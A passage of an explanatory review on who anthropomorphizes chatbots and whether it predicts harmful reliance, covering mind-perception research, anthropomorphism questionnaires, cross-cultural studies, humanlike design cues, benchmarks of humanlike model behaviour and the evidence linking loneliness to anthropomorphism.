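# Who anthropomorphizes chatbots, and does it predict harmful reliance?

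## What does it mean to anthropomorphize a chatbot, and what counts as harmful reliance?

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human qualities to something that is not human. People do it with gods, pets, storms and cars, and they do it with chatbots, programs that hold a conversation in ordinary written or spoken language. They did it before today's chatbots, which are built on large language models that produce fluent text after training on enormous amounts of human writing. ELIZA, a chatbot that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s, ran on simple rules, yet its users credited it with understanding and empathy. Researchers call this the ELIZA effect. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that newer systems intensify it, because fluent dialogue and apparent memory give users much more reason to attribute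 a mind to them. Psychologists want to know who anthropomorphizes and when. There is also a practical worry that people who anthropomorphize chatbots may come to rely on them in harmful ways.

The word "anthropomorphize" covers several things, as an invented case shows. Ruth lives alone and talks most evenings to a companion chatbot, a chatbot that people use mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. It is called Milo, has a warm voice, and produces sentences such as "I missed you today." Ruth believes that Milo understands her, and on some nights she also believes that it feels hurt when she logs off early. She has always treated machines like people, talking to her car and thanking the cash machine.

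Milo's name, voice and sentence about missing Ruth are humanlike design, features that a company built into the product. Ruth's beliefs about Milo are anthropomorphism in the strict sense. Her habit with cars and cash machines is an anthropomorphic tendency, a general disposition to see human qualities in nonhuman things. Freire and colleagues insist on distinguishing design, which concerns how someone builds or presents a system, from anthropomorphism, which concerns how someone interprets it. Ruth's brother could use the same Milo and take it for a clever autocomplete, while another person could see a mind in a nameless text box. So if an experimenter gives a chatbot a name and finds that people then follow its advice more often, the experimenter still needs to measure separately whether those people saw more of a mind in it.

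The definition doesn't require the attribution to be false. Freire and colleagues consider that question separately for each capacity, and they allow that some psychological descriptions of an artificial system may be correct. If the software stores old conversations, Ruth is right that Milo has some kind of memory, but there is much less evidence for her belief that it feels hurt.

### Thinking and feeling

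Ruth's two beliefs, that Milo understands and that Milo can feel hurt, are about different kinds of mental capacity. The standard evidence for this distinction comes from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). Visitors to a website compared 13 characters, two at a time, on 18 mental capacities. The characters included a baby, an adult woman, a frog, a chimpanzee, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. In one comparison, people judged whether a five-year-old girl was more or less able to feel pain than the chimpanzee. Using 2,399 completed surveys, the researchers found two groups of capacities that rose and fell together across the characters. Experience included eleven capacities, among them hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and joy. Agency included seven: self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. People rated God high on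 agency and low on experience.

The same split applies to chatbots. Attribution of experience is the belief that a chatbot can feel, and attribution of intelligence is the belief that it can think, which includes reasoning, planning and remembering. Intelligence in this sense is close to what Gray and colleagues call agency, though agency also includes moral capacities. Recognising emotion fell under agency too, which many readers would not expect. A user who believes that Milo notices her sadness is therefore attributing intelligence to it, and she attributes experience only if she believes that Milo itself is sad.

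The distinction between agency and experience matters for moral judgments. When Gray and colleagues asked which of two characters would deserve more punishment for causing a death, the answers followed agency closely (a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match) and experience weakly (0.22). When they asked which character it would be more painful to harm, the pattern reversed (0.85 for experience and 0.26 for agency). One might guess from this that attributing intelligence to a chatbot is related to whether people take its advice, and attributing experience to whether they feel able to leave it. This is only a guess, because the analysis rests on average ratings of 13 very different characters, one of them a robot, and experience accounted for 88% of the variation among them, against 8% for agency. The study could not show how users of a single chatbot differ on the two dimensions.

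### The questionnaires

Researchers usually measure anthropomorphic tendency with the Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ), which Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley published in 2010. The HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of measures for research on human-robot interaction, reproduces all 15 items in its entry *Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ)* (2025). Five concern animals ("To what extent does the average fish have free will?"), five concern nature, such as the wind and the ocean, and five concern technology ("To what extent does the average robot have consciousness?"). Respondents rate each from 0 to 10. *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory‐of‐mind in brain and behaviour* describes another 15 control items about non-mental traits, such as how lethargic the average camera is, which help identify people who give high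 ratings to everything.

No item mentions a chatbot, and people with the same total score can hold different beliefs about machines. Someone who gives 10 to every animal item and 0 to everything else scores 50, as does someone who gives 5 to every nature and technology item and 0 to the animal items, but only the second person anthropomorphizes technology at all.

With the Godspeed scales, which Bartneck and colleagues published in 2009, people instead rate one particular robot between pairs of opposites on a five-point scale. The anthropomorphism scale has five pairs: fake/natural, machinelike/humanlike, unconscious/conscious, artificial/lifelike, and moving rigidly/moving elegantly. Four companion scales cover animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence and perceived safety. The anthropomorphism scale fits chatbots poorly, because a text window does not move and people may rate a chatbot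 "lifelike" for the quality of its voice without believing there is a mind behind it. The pair artificial/lifelike also appears on the animacy scale, so the two scales are bound to overlap. The HRI Scale Database checks each instrument against a list of good practices in scale construction, and its entry on the *Godspeed scale* (2024) gives a score of 23%, compared with 69% for the IDAQ.

Mind-perception items about the chatbot itself come closest to Ruth's beliefs. In these, users rate how far it can feel pain, plan ahead or have experiences of its own. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) describes measures of this sort, in which users report how much experience, agency, consciousness and general human likeness they ascribe to an AI agent. Two studies of anthropomorphism may disagree because one used the IDAQ and the other used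 items like these, since a person's general tendency to anthropomorphize may not predict much about their response to a given machine.

### Why people see a mind, and why they may act as if they did

The most widely used explanation of anthropomorphism is the three-factor theory that Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) proposed in *On seeing human*. They use one cognitive factor and two motives to explain when people anthropomorphize, since the tendency is common but far from constant.

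The cognitive factor, which they call elicited agent knowledge, is how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind and how well it seems to apply. People know themselves and other people better than they know anything else, so they use that knowledge to reason about unfamiliar things. Humanlike design strengthens this factor. Language may be the strongest cue, because until recently nearly everything that could carry on a varied conversation was a person.

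Effectance motivation is the wish to understand, predict and control one's surroundings. Waytz (2013), in *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, explains why seeing a mind might serve that wish. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 30 people an animation of moving shapes, and all but one described it as a human drama with motives and feelings. Attributing motives turned a jumble of movements into a story in which one thing led to another. Waytz also draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who proposed predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expecting it to act accordingly. When Milo's replies turn curt after a software update, Ruth can explain the change in this way by thinking "Milo is annoyed with me." That explanation comes faster than any account of what the company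 changed, and it gives her something to do next, which is to apologise. On this theory, a chatbot that behaves unpredictably should look more humanlike to its users, and people with a strong need for control should be especially prone to see it that way.

The remaining factor is sociality motivation, the desire for contact and affiliation. People who lack human company may find some of it in nonhuman things, which requires seeing those things as company. How well either motive applies to chatbots is an empirical question, but the theory at least explains why Ruth and her brother can use the same product and come away with different beliefs.

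In the 1990s, Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues proposed a rival account, "computers are social actors" (CASA), that doesn't rely on beliefs. They argued that people apply the rules of human interaction to computers automatically, out of habit, while denying that computers deserve such treatment. According to Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, they saw anthropomorphism as a conscious belief that takes effort, and the social response as an unconscious reaction that comes first.

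Their best-known experiment concerned politeness. A desktop computer taught each participant 20 facts about American culture, gave a 12-question test, and then displayed praise for its own teaching. Participants then rated the computer's performance, some on that same machine and others on an identical one in another room. People tend to soften their opinion of someone who asks for it face to face, and participants did the same with the computer. Ratings averaged 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other, even though the computer had no face, voice or name and never referred to itself as "I".

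That result came from ten people in each condition. Heyselaar repeated the procedure with 132 people and found no difference, with 5.7 on both the same machine and the other one. Heyselaar interprets this to mean that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new, in which case the effect will fade for chatbots too. Alternatively, participants in 2022 may have assumed that all the computers shared data over a network, and so been polite to both. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* cites the failed replication but argues that the account should still hold for chatbots, because they remain new and give much richer social cues than a desktop computer. The replication seriously weakens the claim that such responses are universal and permanent, but it does not show that they are absent when people talk to chatbots.

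A user who types "please" and "thank you" to a chatbot may have no beliefs about its mind. Courtesy, self-disclosure and even affection are therefore weak evidence of such beliefs, and a questionnaire that measures anthropomorphism only through beliefs could miss people who respond to chatbots socially without holding them.

### From trust to problematic use

If Ruth does see a mind in Milo, whether that harms her depends on what she does and what happens to her. Researchers' terms for harmful reliance are even less consistent than their terms for anthropomorphism. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found "reliance", "dependence", "addiction" and "compulsive use" used interchangeably. One research team said it was studying reliance but actually studied emotional bonding. One 2025 paper treats AI dependence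 as a form of behavioural addiction, while another from the same year holds that dependence is generally milder than addiction.

Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, offers the clearest scheme because it separates concepts that need different evidence. Yan classified 51 published papers without a second reader to check the classification, and presents the scheme as provisional. The table follows Yan's distinctions, with emotional dependence listed separately from problematic use.

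| Term | Meaning | In Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | An expectation that the chatbot is competent, reliable or well-meaning | She thinks Milo is probably right about her lease |
| Reliance | Acting on a chatbot's output, or handing it a task or judgement | She has Milo draft the letter to her landlord |
| Over-reliance | Reliance without the checking that the chatbot's error rate calls for | She posts the letter without looking up the law it cites |
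| Attachment | Emotional closeness to the chatbot | She looks forward to the evening talk and misses it when she travels |
| Emotional dependence | Needing the chatbot to manage one's feelings, with distress when it is unavailable | After a bad day she cannot settle until Milo answers, and an outage leaves her frantic |
| Problematic use | Use that the person cannot control or continues despite harm | She has tried to cut down and failed, and she is losing sleep over it |

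A person can show some of these without the others. Ruth could trust Milo's legal advice and never act on it, or over-rely on a work chatbot she has no feelings for. Dagnino and colleagues sort the studies they reviewed into compulsive use, cognitive over-reliance and emotional dependence, and note that the last two can occur in the same person.

Relying on a chatbot is often sensible. Whether it becomes over-reliance depends on how often the chatbot is wrong and how much harm a mistake would do, so accepting a drug dose without checking it is riskier than accepting a film recommendation. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) cites an older distinction from automation research between misuse, relying on a system beyond its competence, and disuse, rejecting a system that would have helped. If people follow a humanlike chatbot's advice more often, they may therefore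 be better or worse off, depending on whether the advice is good.

Frequent use and affection also need careful interpretation. Ruth's nightly conversations might crowd out her friends, or they might help her through a winter when she has few. Yan cites an observational study of long-term users of a companion app in which stronger attachment was associated with less loneliness, better well-being and a clearer sense of self. The study cannot show that attachment caused these benefits, but its findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that attachment is a symptom. Yan therefore uses "dependence" only for cases with impaired control or actual harm. A questionnaire score for problematic use is a research measure, not a diagnosis.

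*Human-like conversational agents as social partners* uses a looser definition than Yan's. It applies the term "dependency-like use" to persistent reliance that *may* displace human support or impair autonomy. This definition could include a slow withdrawal from other people that the user does not yet experience as a problem, but it would also include many people who are not being harmed. Yan's stricter test suits a claim that chatbots harm people because it requires evidence of harm, though it may well miss early cases.

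### What it means to say that one thing predicts another

Researchers mean several different things when they write that anthropomorphism "predicts" dependence. Often they mean that, in a single survey, people who saw more of a mind in a chatbot also reported more dependence. This correlation could arise because seeing a mind leads to dependence, because dependence leads people to see a mind, or because loneliness produces both. Yan holds that studies of this kind do not establish prediction. Of the 22 empirical studies in Yan's synthesis that bear on such relationships, Yan rated 16 as weak evidence about direction, six as moderate and none as strong.

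To say that anthropomorphism predicts dependence in the everyday sense, researchers must measure anthropomorphism first and dependence weeks or months later. Even then, something already present at the start, such as loneliness, could cause both. To show cause, researchers need to randomly assign people to a humanlike or a plain chatbot, so that on average the groups differ in nothing else. A single study can produce both predictive and causal findings. Fabes and colleagues describe a four-week experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI that randomly assigned, among other things, whether people used text or voice. The experiment also found that people who began with more trust in the chatbot ended up more dependent. Because trust was not randomly assigned, this finding shows that trust predicted dependence, but not that it caused it.

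*“Cute Companion” or “Awful Thing”*, a study of attitudes to social robots as pets, found a correlation of 0.21 between people's IDAQ scores, which measure the tendency to anthropomorphize, and their openness to robots as companions. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no straight-line relationship, and its square gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with the other. Here the square is about 0.04, so roughly 4% of the variation in openness went along with anthropomorphic tendency. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 57 of every 100 people in the upper half on anthropomorphic tendency will be more open to robot companions than the typical person, compared with about 43 of every 100 in the lower half. A difference this size can matter across millions of users, but it is of little help in identifying which of them are at risk.

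A moderator is a third variable that changes how strong an effect or association is. Yan cites a survey in which the strength of the link between problematic chatbot use and traits such as social anxiety depended on how much of a mind users perceived in the chatbot. A mediator carries the effect of one variable to another. For example, a warm voice leads Ruth to believe that Milo cares about her, and that belief leads her to take its advice. Guingrich and Graziano treat anthropomorphism as a mediator in their randomized study of how companion chatbots affect people's social lives.

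It is hard to prove that a belief about a chatbot explains the chatbot's effect on behaviour, because researchers can randomly assign who gets a chatbot, or which voice it has, but not what people believe about it. Some people in the warm-voice group will see a caring mind and others will not, and they may also differ in loneliness, age or other ways that affect whether they take advice. The experiment can show that the voice changed both the belief and the behaviour, but in most such studies the evidence that the belief changed the behaviour is correlational.

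## How common is it, and which features of a chatbot prompt it?

Most people will describe a chatbot in human terms after a few minutes' conversation if a questionnaire offers them those terms. For *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues recruited 1,100 people in ten countries between August and October 2024. Each person spent about four minutes chatting in their own language with OpenAI's GPT-4o on everyday topics such as food. The researchers told participants that they were talking to a chatbot and instructed it not to claim a body, emotions or a human identity. Participants then rated the chatbot on ten attributes, using five-point scales with a neutral midpoint.

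About 68% of participants placed the chatbot on the humanlike side of the scale and 25% on the machinelike side. Even more rated it intelligent (90%), empathetic (78%) or conscious (75%). These figures are high for a short chat about food with an openly artificial partner. Most participants (76%) also said they would prefer future AI systems to be more humanlike than this one.

### Rating a chatbot "conscious"

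The participants also explained in their own words what had made the chatbot feel human or not human. Three of the researchers listed themes from a sample of the answers, and a language model searched everyone's answers for them. Conversation flow came up in 32% of cases, the chatbot's grasp of the user's perspective in 24%, and its speed of response in 22.5%. Only 9% of people mentioned intelligence. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, although three-quarters had endorsed it on the rating scale. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that people respond to how a chatbot writes and builds rapport, and that a rating item may suggest the idea of consciousness to them.

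The open answers are good evidence about what people notice, but much weaker evidence that people don't believe the chatbot is conscious, because the open questions were about cues rather than beliefs. Nobody can observe consciousness in a chat window, so a person who was convinced that the chatbot was conscious might still have answered by pointing to its quick, relevant replies, much as someone who knows that a friend is upset will point to her tone of voice.

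Surveys that word the question differently get very different figures. According to the University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* (2024), the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming found that two-thirds of 300 Americans credited ChatGPT with at least some consciousness. The Sentience Institute surveyed 3,500 Americans in several waves from 2021, and BroBible reported that one-fifth of them thought some AI was already sentient. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) defined subjective experience for US adults as covering both perceiving and feeling, then asked how likely it was that any AI system had it in May 2024. The median answer was 5%, compared with 1% among AI researchers.

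These results may conflict less than they seem to. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that ChatGPT feels anything could reasonably pick a point just above the bottom of a scale from no consciousness to a lot of it, and would then be counted among the two-thirds. The same person would probably answer "no" or "not sure" if asked directly.

A respondent may also agree that a chatbot is conscious without believing it. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, distinguishes ten attitudes that people could be expressing when they call a chatbot conscious. People may agree because that seems to be the expected answer, or to show loyalty to a group, such as a forum for fans of a companion app. Ruth might treat Milo's feelings as real, as a reader might treat a fictional character's. Someone else might treat chatbots as conscious to be on the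 safe side, without judging that they are. The ten also include half-held beliefs, full beliefs and delusions. To tell these attitudes apart, a researcher would have to find out whether the idea affects people's other reasoning and decisions, for example whether Ruth would hesitate to delete Milo.

The 75% figure therefore shows how readily people call a chatbot "conscious" when offered the word, not that three-quarters of users believe it has an inner life.

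### Differences between people and countries

Comparisons between groups who answered the same question are more informative than the overall level. In the ten-country study, countries fell into two clusters by how humanlike participants rated the chatbot. The average rating was 3.98 out of 5 in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. This difference is a little over half the typical spread of ratings within a cluster, so the clusters overlap a great deal. Ratings tended to rise with a country's cultural distance from the United States (correlation 0.52), but with only ten countries this could easily be chance.

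Ratings also rose with age and then fell. If the researchers entered age in years, their coefficients imply a peak in the late forties, roughly half a point above the rating of an otherwise similar 20-year-old. Ratings did not differ significantly between men and women or between light and heavy users of AI. In Colombatto and Fleming's survey, by contrast, people who used ChatGPT more were more likely to call it conscious. But the two studies asked about different things, and that survey's correlation could arise because people who already see a mind in ChatGPT enjoy using it more.

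A common explanation for cultural differences is that East Asian countries have an animist tradition, in which spirits or minds inhabit natural objects, and that this makes people there readier to see a mind in a machine. *Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks* makes this argument about robots. Some findings fit it. *Imagining Others' Minds* cites higher scores among adults in China and India than in the United States on the IDAQ, the general questionnaire on the tendency to anthropomorphize. *How Human-like Behavior of Service Robot Affects Social Distance* found that Chinese participants rated a service robot as more humanlike than Americans did. Neither finding is much evidence that animism is the cause, because the IDAQ's nature items partly measure animism itself, and the robot study relies on earlier research for its claim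 that Chinese people are more animist.

Folk (2025), in *When, why and for whom do social chatbots provide feelings of social connection?*, examined the link more directly. In one study, 675 students of East Asian or European descent at a Canadian university said how much they would enjoy a warm conversation with a chatbot. Those of East Asian descent expected to enjoy it more, but the two groups did not differ in animism. They differed in general anthropomorphism, but this did not significantly account for the gap in expected enjoyment. Only the answers to one question, whether the average robot has consciousness, significantly accounted for the gap, and Folk singled out that question after the fact.

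In Folk's other study, of 360 American, 310 Japanese and 314 Chinese adults, both East Asian groups scored higher than the Americans on animism and on anthropomorphism of technology. They also expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot more. Anthropomorphism of technology partly accounted for this difference, even in every model that also included animism. Animism contributed significantly in only some models. The analysis is correlational, so it can't show whether seeing a mind in technology makes people look forward to chatbots or the reverse.

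Participants in Folk's studies did not talk to a chatbot. When Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had people talk to one, Japan and South Korea fell in the lower cluster for how humanlike people found it, along with Germany and the United States. The higher cluster included Egypt, Brazil and Mexico, where most people are Muslim or Christian. In a later experiment by the same team, some humanlike design features made Japanese participants less inclined to use the chatbot again. The researchers suggest that familiarity with humanlike machines may have raised expectations in Japan. People in different countries may also use rating scales differently, and the chatbot may have been more fluent in some languages than in others. The cross-country study had about 100 people per country and none in China, where the researchers could not access the model, so it cannot show why countries differ. But it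 is evidence against the idea that an animist tradition reliably makes people see a chatbot as more humanlike.

### Cues in the chatbot itself

What a chatbot writes clearly affects how humanlike people think it is. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,101 people to one of two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They instructed one version to show many humanlike behaviours, such as empathy and talk of its own feelings, and the other to show few. After 10 to 20 minutes of conversation, people rated the first version 4.0 and the second 3.25 on the five-point Godspeed anthropomorphism scale. A randomly chosen person from the first group would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the second about 70% of the time, counting ties as half.

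Participants also described the chatbot in a short paragraph, and a language model estimated whether a human pronoun or "it" would fit each description better. In the typical description, a human pronoun was about four times as likely as "it" for the more humanlike version and about three times as likely for the other. This second measure is useful because it doesn't ask people to endorse a word. The two versions differed in many behaviours at once, so we can't tell from the experiment which mattered most.

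A human name and face are the easiest cues to add, but alone they may do little to make a chatbot seem humanlike. In *Why should I use social chatbots?*, 180 people rated five social chatbots, both with human names and appearances and with generic ones. The average anthropomorphism rating was 3.62 with the human features and 3.56 without them, which was not a statistically significant difference. People were slightly more willing to use the chatbots with human features, but this difference was not significant after adjusting for age and gender.

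**Expressed emotion.** *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) describes an experiment by Allen and Caviola in which an AI's emotional displays did little to change people's beliefs about whether it was sentient. Participants could earn more money by "harming" the AI. When they did, the program described its suffering vividly and at length and begged them to stop. When they held back, it expressed relief or gratitude in equal detail. Participants tended to treat the display as pretence. Emotional language may thus make a chatbot seem more like a person without persuading people that it has feelings.

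**First-person pronouns and voice.** Ibrahim and colleagues found first-person pronouns in more than half of the messages from each of four widely used models. Because these pronouns are so common, they can't explain why people see more of a mind in one mainstream chatbot than in another. Voice varies more between products, and it carries tone and hesitation that text lacks. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested a text-only chatbot and caution that one that speaks might provoke stronger reactions. Cohn and colleagues found in a 2024 experiment that adding speech made people anthropomorphize a system more.

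**Memory.** A quarter of the participants in the ten-country study brought up whether the chatbot understood their perspective, and a chatbot that recalls earlier remarks can give that impression. *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) examined how long personal disclosures affect a model's replies. It compared conversations in which a simulated user made personal disclosures and then returned to small talk with conversations that were small talk throughout. There were 38 differences in behaviour across four models just after the disclosures. Four turns of small talk later, 30 remained, though the typical difference had shrunk to 58% of its original size.

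In one case the simulated user mentioned panic attacks and then moved on to practical matters. When the user later needed to find a document, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave advice on what to do if the search set off another attack. Kwok and colleagues say they don't know whether a real user would find this attentive or unnecessary. It could make a chatbot seem caring, or like a program that hadn't adjusted to the change of subject.

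**Typing delay.** Over a fifth of the open answers in the ten-country study mentioned response speed, but that count combines praise and complaints. Some people may find an instant reply attentive, while others find it mechanical. In their later experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that people rated a chatbot with varied reply times as more humanlike, but it also had a name, a human emoji and a more casual style, so the delay may have contributed little.

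### Describing a chatbot as a companion

People form beliefs about chatbots from advertising and news as well as from use. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such messages by randomly assigning 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos or none. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools and covered the tasks they suit, and the third presented them as potential companions with agency and intentions. All three ran for less than five minutes and had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models possess each of 40 mental capacities.

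The companion video raised ratings of cognitive capacities, such as reasoning and remembering, to 5.00, compared with 4.47 in the other groups. It raised ratings of capacities the researchers called emotional, which also included free will and self-awareness, from 1.62 to 2.15. Ratings of bodily capacities stayed near the bottom of the scale. The machine and tool videos did not lower ratings relative to watching no video, perhaps because most people already thought of language models more or less as machines or tools.

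Some participants may have given the answers that the companion video seemed to call for. But the effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had mentioned, so viewers were at least drawing further conclusions from it. The low emotional ratings are also a reason to be cautious about the ten-country study, in which three-quarters of the sample rated a chatbot "conscious". Only weeks later, in November 2024, Americans who had not seen the companion video rated language models very low on self-awareness and feeling.

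Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 people in August 2025 and again found higher ratings after the companion video. Ratings of cognitive capacities had fallen over nine months from 5.58 to 5.22 on the items both studies used, while emotional ratings had barely changed. Models had improved over that period, so people do not automatically see more of a mind in a more capable system.

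This time participants also answered eight difficult factual questions with the help of responses from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half came with an explanation that contradicted the answer. People who had watched the companion video accepted Theta's answer 77% of the time, almost the same as those who had watched the machine video (75%), the tool video (74%) or nothing (76%). The machine video did make people less likely to accept responses that contradicted themselves (57%, compared with 62% across all groups). In the original experiment, viewers of the companion video reported less trust in language models' output than viewers of the tool video. A message can therefore lead people to see more of a mind in a chatbot without making them rely on it more, at least for trivia questions with nothing at stake.

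### Measuring humanlike behaviour in models

Developers can't run a thousand-person trial every time a model changes, so researchers have automated part of the testing. Ibrahim and colleagues tested the two versions of Gemini on people to validate their benchmark, AnthroBench. It tracks 14 behaviours in four groups: claims to be a person, claims to have a body, expressions of inner states, and relationship-building, which includes empathy and validation of the user's feelings.

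The researchers wrote 120 opening questions, such as "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?", and adapted each to eight scenarios in friendship, life coaching, career development and everyday planning. That produced 960 conversations per model. A second language model played the user for five turns, and three more models judged each reply. A behaviour counted as present when at least two judges agreed that it was, except for first-person pronouns, which a program counted. The judges agreed with human raters about as often as human raters agreed with one another.

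GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large, all models from 2024, showed similar patterns of humanlike behaviour. Relationship-building was the most frequent group of behaviours, followed by first-person pronouns, and conversations about friendship contained the most humanlike behaviour overall. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening exchange, so a one-question test would have missed them. A model was more likely to give a humanlike reply if it had just given one. The test conversations lasted five turns, far shorter than Ruth's months of evening conversations.

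Kwok and colleagues applied AnthroBench's measures to newer models in October 2026. They compared eight models, among them GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, with human supporters in a collection of emotional-support conversations. All eight showed much more empathy and validation than the human supporters, whether the user was opening up, pulling back or doing one after the other. The models also scored higher on a measure from another benchmark, INTIMA, of behaviour that encourages the user to keep talking. On INTIMA's measure of anthropomorphism, some models scored above the human supporters and others below. The comparison is not exact, because the models talked to simulated users and the humans to real ones. Still, it suggests that a high score on AnthroBench need not mean that a model closely resembles a person.

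Other researchers measure humanlike behaviour in order to increase it. *AnthroDial* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that scores models higher for behaving like a real person in open-ended conversation. A model can delay a message, revise it before sending, follow up unprompted or let the conversation lapse. Judge models then score qualities such as natural language, emotional fit and initiative. Liu and colleagues compared seven models this way, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and then used the same scores as a reward to train a smaller model. They have game characters and companions in mind, where developers may want more of the behaviour that Ibrahim and colleagues built AnthroBench to monitor.

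## Do loneliness or a need for control make people see a mind in a chatbot?

A chatbot's design explains only part of why people see a mind in it. The three-factor theory also includes two motives in the user: a desire for company, which loneliness should increase, and a desire for control. Psychologists first tested these ideas with alarm clocks, pets, gods and robots. When researchers later tested the loneliness idea with a companion chatbot, loneliness mattered less than whether people wanted company at the time.

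### The first loneliness experiments

The idea that lonely people find company in objects draws heavily on three studies in *Creating Social Connection Through Inferential Reproduction* (Epley, Akalis and colleagues, 2008). In the first, 20 people rated four gadgets in an online survey that also measured their loneliness. One gadget was Clocky, an alarm clock on wheels that rolls away so that its owner has to get out of bed to switch it off. The lonelier participants were more likely to attribute human traits to such gadgets, according to Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*.

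With only 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant. A study this small will usually miss a modest link, and if it does find one, it will make the link look much stronger than it is.

In the other two studies, the researchers tried to make people feel lonely, to test whether loneliness causes anything. In one of them, both believers and non-believers in God took a long personality test. The researchers told participants their real extraversion scores and then gave them an invented forecast of their later lives, which the real scores were meant to make credible. They told half of the participants that they would be lonely. On average, these people then reported stronger belief in things like ghosts and miracles than people with a happier forecast.

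In the last study, people watched a film clip chosen to make them feel cut off, frightened or neither. Those who felt cut off reported stronger supernatural beliefs than the other groups. They also chose more humanlike words when asked to describe a pet they knew using three words from a list of 14. The frightened group did not show these effects, which suggests that a bad mood alone does not explain them.

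The two experiments that induced loneliness measured belief in supernatural beings and descriptions of pets. Only the survey of 20 people was about machines, and it was correlational. Later writers have sometimes missed this. Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* cites the 2008 paper for the claim that people ascribed more mind to AI agents after hearing that they would end up alone. But the people who heard that forecast had answered questions about the supernatural.

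### Larger samples

Bartz, Tchalova and Fenerci (2016), in *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism*, repeated the gadget study with 178 people and added an experiment. If a need for company makes people anthropomorphize, meeting that need should make them do it less, so the researchers asked some participants to think about an important and meaningful relationship and others to think about an acquaintance. According to Vice's *Lonely people are more likely to see objects as humanlike*, participants did exercises such as visualising the person, then read about four gadgets, including Clocky. They rated each gadget on social qualities, such as having a mind of its own, and non-social ones, such as efficiency.

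Lonelier people again saw more humanlike qualities in the gadgets, and people who were reminded of a close relationship saw fewer. Because the researchers assigned the reminder, the second result is evidence that it caused the difference. Unlike the 2008 experiments, this result concerns machines.

Bartz and colleagues also measured attachment anxiety, a lasting worry about being rejected or abandoned in close relationships, and it predicted anthropomorphism better than loneliness did. The Association for Psychological Science's *Thinking of Loved Ones Lessens Our Need to “Reconnect” Through Anthropomorphism* reports no such link for attachment avoidance, a discomfort with closeness. Avoidant and anxious people can be equally lonely, but anxious people watch for signs that somebody might be there. The researchers concluded that anthropomorphism reflects an active search for connection. The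 pattern fits that conclusion, but anxious people differ from others in many ways, and researchers can't randomly assign attachment anxiety to rule those differences out.

A much bigger study then found weak or no support for the idea that lonelier people anthropomorphize more. In *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*, Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024) surveyed 885 Americans about gadgets, pets and supernatural beings. The study was a Registered Report, meaning that reviewers approved the methods before the researchers collected any data, so the researchers couldn't choose an analysis based on its results. A sample of 885 would detect a true correlation of only 0.1 about 85% of the time, so if a link exists on these measures, it is probably very small.

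Chambers (2024), the editor who handled the paper, calls it a non-replication in *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism*, and adds that attempts to induce loneliness had also produced mixed results. One attempt was part of the Open Science Collaboration (2015), a project that repeated 100 published psychology studies. It found insufficient evidence that making people feel disconnected strengthens their supernatural beliefs.

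The null result also warrants caution. In their *Reply to PCIRR S2 decision letter reviews #750*, the replicators acknowledge that many answers were at the very bottom of the scale. If nearly everyone says that an alarm clock has no mind, there is little variation left for loneliness to explain. The different measures of anthropomorphism also barely correlated with one another, so they may not have captured a single tendency. And the researchers kept the original gadgets, which may have seemed more remarkable in 2008. They point out that critics of a failed replication can object whether researchers keep outdated materials or change them.

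Even so, the size and design of this study make it better evidence on chronic loneliness than the two earlier ones. It provides less evidence on Bartz and colleagues' other two findings, because it did not include a reminder of a close relationship and was not designed to test attachment anxiety.

The link between loneliness and anthropomorphism may also depend on the machine. In *Social Robots As Companions for Lonely Hearts* (2023), people watched videos of social robots, and the link differed with the robot's appearance. If so, we shouldn't expect lonely people to see minds in machines generally, and results from an alarm clock may not apply to a chatbot that asks about the user's day.

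### When feeling connected has the opposite effect

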